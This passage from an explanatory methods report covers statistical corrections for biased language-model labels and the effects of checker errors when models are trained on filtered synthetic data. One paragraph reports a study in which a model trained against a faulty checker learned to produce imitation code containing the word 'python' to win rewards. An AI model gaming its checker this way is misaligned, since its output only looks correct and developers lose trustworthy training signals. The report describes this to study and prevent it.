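*Two Wrongs, No Right* (2026) therefore recommends checking a model's error rate for each category rather than relying on its average accuracy. In the forum example, the researcher would also need to check each forum separately. Reviewers who can see the model's suggestions can't be relied on to remove such patterns, as illustrated by the shift in theme counts that Schroeder and colleagues found.

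### Correcting many labels with a few independent ones

A researcher can remove the model's bias from an estimate without finding every wrong label. She needs a random sample of records that people have judged independently. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed a general method for this. Its simplest version, which survey statisticians already knew as the difference estimator, is

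estimate = (mean model label for all records) + (mean of human label minus model label in the checked sample)

Suppose a model labels 10,000 posts and calls 30% of them hateful. The true share is 20%, because the model flags every hateful post and also some harmless ones. The researcher draws 500 posts at random and has people label them without seeing the model's answers. In this sample, people call 20% of the posts hateful and the model calls 30% hateful. The researcher therefore subtracts 10 percentage points from the model's 30% for the full set, which gives a corrected estimate of 20%.

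If the judges see the model's labels and adopt them 60% of the time, they will call 26% of the posts hateful (0.6 × 30% + 0.4 × 20%). The mean difference is then only −4 points, so the "corrected" estimate is 26%. Checking more posts this way would not help, because the judges would still pass on 60% of the model's bias.

The uncertainty has two parts, one from the checked sample of *n* records and one from the full set of *N*:

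95% margin of error = 1.96 × √[(variance of model label minus human label) / *n* + (variance of model labels) / *N*]

The first part usually dominates because *n* is small. It shrinks when the model and the judges rarely differ, so a better model gives a more precise estimate. The table applies the formula to the example, using the ordinary margin of error where there is only one set of labels:

| Labels used | Estimated share of hateful posts | 95% confidence interval |
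|---|---|---|
| 10,000 model labels | 30% | 29.1–30.9% |
| 500 independent human labels | 20% | 16.5–23.5% |
| 10,000 model labels, corrected with 500 independent labels | 20% | 17.2–22.8% |
| 10,000 model labels, corrected with 500 labels from people who saw the suggestions | 26% | 24.1–27.9% |
| 10,000 reviewed labels, corrected with 500 independent labels | 20% | 17.7–22.3% |

Judges who follow the model's suggestions bias the estimate and also make it look more precise. They differ from the model less often, and the formula counts that agreement as evidence that the model is accurate. The interval in the fourth row is narrower than the one above it and doesn't contain the true value.

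In the last row, people have reviewed all 10,000 labels while seeing the model's suggestions, and the researcher corrects the reviewed labels instead of the model's own. The method works for any cheap set of labels, so she can use a reviewed dataset even if the review was poor. But the review added little to this estimate, since about 310 more independent labels would have narrowed the interval in the third row as much as the review did. Review makes more sense when she needs individual labels to be right, for example to decide which posts to remove.

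### How to choose the records to check

This correction works only if the checked records represent the rest. In the basic version, Angelopoulos and colleagues assume that the checked and unchecked records come from the same population. For example, a sample of last year's posts may not reveal the errors a model makes with this year's slang.

The sample doesn't have to give every record the same chance of selection. In *design-based supervised learning*, the method that Egami and colleagues propose, the researcher may check some kinds of record more often than others, provided she knows each record's chance of selection and none of these chances is zero. A program first learns to predict the human label from the model's label and other information about the record. Each checked record then receives a corrected label:

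corrected label = predicted label + (human label − predicted label) / (chance of selection)

Unchecked records keep the predicted label. Suppose the program gives a post a 0.3 probability of being hateful, the post had a 5% chance of being selected for checking, and the judge labels it hateful (1). Its corrected label is 0.3 + 0.7/0.05, or 14.3. That value isn't meaningful for a single post, but the post represents 20 like it, and the average over all posts is correct. The researcher can then use the corrected labels in a regression, such as one that tests whether hateful posts get more replies.

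Ordinary review often breaks the rule about selection. If people check only the model's low-confidence labels, mistakes among the high-confidence labels have no chance of entering the sample. A researcher could instead check 20% of the low-confidence labels and 2% of the others, and record both percentages.

Human judges can also make mistakes without seeing any suggestions. In *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels*, Chew and Williams (2026) simulated 50,000 records, with two people labelling a tenth of them. Some records were hard for both the people and the model. When the researchers treated the human labels as correct, none of the 95% confidence intervals for a regression coefficient contained the true value. Majority labels did no better, because the two people tended to make the same mistakes.

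In the simulation, the intervals worked as intended once an adjudicator, assumed to be right, had decided the labels for a random part of the human sample. Using the other human labels as additional evidence reduced the typical error by up to 17%. Chew and Williams recommend sending the adjudicator more disagreements than agreements, but always including some agreements. This is especially important after review, because when a reviewer wrongly accepts the model's suggestion, the error appears as an agreement.

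### How many independent labels are enough

*Benchmarking Debiasing Methods for LLM-based Parameter Estimates* (Audinet de Pieuchon, Daoud and colleagues, 2025) compared the two correction methods on four collections of text. With fewer than 200 expert labels, both methods gave unstable estimates. With more, their estimates were on average closer to the right answer than estimates from the expert labels alone. Design-based supervised learning usually did better than prediction-powered inference, but on a collection about misinformation it did worse than using only the expert labels, and the researchers couldn't identify why.

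A poor model can add more noise than information. Angelopoulos (2023), in *PPI++*, describes a method that gives the model's labels less weight when they are less useful, and calls it "essentially never worse" than using human labels alone. Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch*, show that it can be worse in small samples, because the researcher has to estimate the weight from the same few human labels. For data that follow a bell curve, the method improves on human labels alone only if the correlation between model and human labels exceeds 1/√(*n* − 2). That threshold is 0.24 with 20 human labels and 0.10 with 102, so the problem mainly affects very small samples or very poor models. They also found that using the same labels to set the weight and calculate the uncertainty tends to make confidence intervals too narrow.

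Correcting the bias can also cause researchers to miss real effects. Baumann and colleagues found that the corrections reduced false positives to the expected level but raised the rate of missed effects by up to 60 percentage points. With 100 human labels and no model labels, false positives occurred about 10% of the time, compared with 30% to 40% when researchers mixed human and model labels without correction. A small set of independent human labels may be enough for a researcher who mainly wants to avoid false positives.

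Where independent labels are too expensive, *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (Egami and Shin, 2026) proposes using at least three imperfect sets of labels, such as those from three different models. The method requires the errors in these sets to be independent after accounting for features of the text, such as its difficulty. Three reviewers who saw the same suggestion would violate this condition because their mistakes would be correlated, which would also bias a capture–recapture estimate.

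### Training a model on filtered data

AI developers also train models on checked synthetic data, usually after deleting the records that a checker rejects. In most of the research, the checker is a program or another model, so the results apply to human reviewers only by analogy.

Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, worked out when such filtering succeeds for labels with two options. With the catch rate *s* and the false-alarm rate *f*, the highest error rate that the original labels can have is

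maximum *e* = 1 / [1 + (1 − *s*)/(1 − *f*)]

For the earlier reviewer, who catches 60% of errors and wrongly flags 5% of correct records, this threshold is an error rate of 70%, at which half of the labels she keeps are wrong. It is far above her 7.7% break-even point for changing records because the standard for training is much easier to meet. Below 70%, most of the labels she keeps are correct, and a simple model with unlimited data can learn the right rule, while above 70% the model learns the opposite rule. In *Maximizing the Potential of Synthetic Data*, El Firdoussi, Seddik and colleagues (2024) found that performance declined gradually rather than suddenly in a more realistic setting.

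This generous limit applies only if the errors follow no pattern. In *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied a checker with a consistent bias, which accepts records that fit a slightly wrong estimate of the truth. Filtering helps at first if it removes more random error than it adds bias. But when developers repeatedly train a model on its own filtered output, the model moves towards the checker's estimate.

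For example, suppose the true share of hateful posts is 20%, the model's estimate is 30% and the checker's is 26%. If each round halves the distance to the checker, the model's estimate will fall to 28%, then 27%, and settle at 26%. A model that started at 21% would get worse, because it would also move toward 26%. Yi and colleagues saw similar behaviour in a model that drew handwritten digits and started with only 500 real images. Strong checkers produced large early gains that levelled off, while weak ones led to an early plateau or a decline.

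Anchoring on the model's suggestions may do less lasting harm than a fixed bias if the reviewer corrects labels instead of deleting them. Suppose she adopts 60% of the model's errors and fixes the rest, and each new model reproduces her labels exactly. The estimate then falls from 30% to 26%, 23.6% and 22.2%, approaching the correct value of 20%. It stops improving if she comes to believe the model's mistakes, as participants did in Vicente and Matute's experiments.

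### False acceptances and false rejections in training

Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Verifier is the Curriculum*, tested which kind of checking error matters more. They trained a small model on 1,300 of its own computer programs and varied the share that worked. The model then solved more new problems than before:

| Share of training programs that worked | Gain in problems solved |
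|---|---|
| 100% | 7.4 points |
| 75% | 5.4 points |
| 50% | 3.6 points |
| 25% | 1.9 points |

The gain was nearly proportional to the share of working programs. In a separate comparison, withholding three-quarters of the working programs made almost no difference as long as enough remained to fill the training set, whereas including faulty programs lowered the result by 1.6 points. A developer who can generate more records and delete the doubtful ones can therefore tolerate wrongly flagging many good records, but a researcher who changes the records she flags cannot.

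Sheen and Zhou (2026), in *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification*, show mathematically that stricter filtering can make the trained model worse, even when the checker measures every error exactly. Stricter filtering leaves fewer records, and it can favour those the model already handles well.

*Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) describes another problem, which is that accepted answers are more likely to be wrong when the questions are difficult. Suppose a checker accepts every right answer and 5% of wrong ones. If a model answers a question correctly half the time, about 5% of its accepted answers will be wrong. If it answers correctly only 1% of the time, about 83% will be wrong. Answers accepted only after many attempts therefore deserve the closest review.

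Patterns in the checker's errors matter most in *reinforcement learning*, where a model tries many answers and learns to produce those the checker rewards. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, trained models on arithmetic with deliberately faulty checkers. Learning only slowed when the checker made moderate random errors or rejected right answers in a particular format. But when the checker accepted any answer containing the word "python", one model learned to write imitation code with an arbitrary number as its output, and its accuracy fell almost to zero. This can happen even if the checker accepts very few wrong answers when training begins, because the model learns to produce more of the wrong answers that the checker accepts.

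*An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) reports a more optimistic finding, that errors mainly affect the speed of learning if the checker is still informative. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of 58 studies, concludes that most of the apparent contradictions disappear after accounting for the type of error. To decide whether a reviewer's approvals are safe to use as a reward, a developer therefore needs to know which wrong answers she tends to accept as well as her average catch rate.

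### What a statement of validation should report

"Manually reviewed", the kind of description that came with some of the faulty datasets in the audits, gives a later user none of the figures these calculations need. This table shows what a useful statement could contain, using the example of the hateful posts:

| What to report | Example |
|---|---|
| Definition of a correct label | The written rule for "hateful", with borderline cases |
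| Who reviewed | Trained coders, one per post |
| What they saw | The post and the model's label |
| What happened to rejected labels | Coders changed them; the release includes the originals |
| Share changed | 4% |
| Catch rate | 40% (20 of 50 errors; 95% confidence interval 28–54%) |
| False-alarm rate | 0 of 450 correct labels (probably below 0.7%) |
| Independent sample | 500 posts, each with a 5% chance of selection, labelled by people who saw neither the model's label nor the reviewer's |
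| Result in that sample | 20% hateful, compared with 26% in the reviewed labels |

A 4% share of changed labels could mean that the model made few mistakes or, as here, that reviewers missed most of them. Comparing the original labels with the independent sample shows which explanation is right. If users are likely to compare groups, such as the two forums, the researcher should report error rates for each group.

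Existing guidelines cover much of this. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) has a checklist of what researchers should report, including a description of a blinded review by two people with adjudication, the size of the validation sample and how they selected it, and estimates with and without correction. For human review, the checklist includes how often people overturned the model's labels and how often they agreed with the model, but these measures can't replace a catch rate and a false-alarm rate.

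*Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025) requires researchers to define the quality they measure and to share any instrument they develop to measure it. It also recommends describing the reviewers' backgrounds when the judgment depends on values or culture, as it would for hateful posts.

Both guidelines are mainly for researchers who report their own analysis. The maker of a dataset doesn't know what others will estimate with it, and a correction for the overall share of hateful posts won't correct a comparison between forums. She should therefore release the independent labels, along with each record's chance of selection, so that other researchers can calculate the correction for their question.
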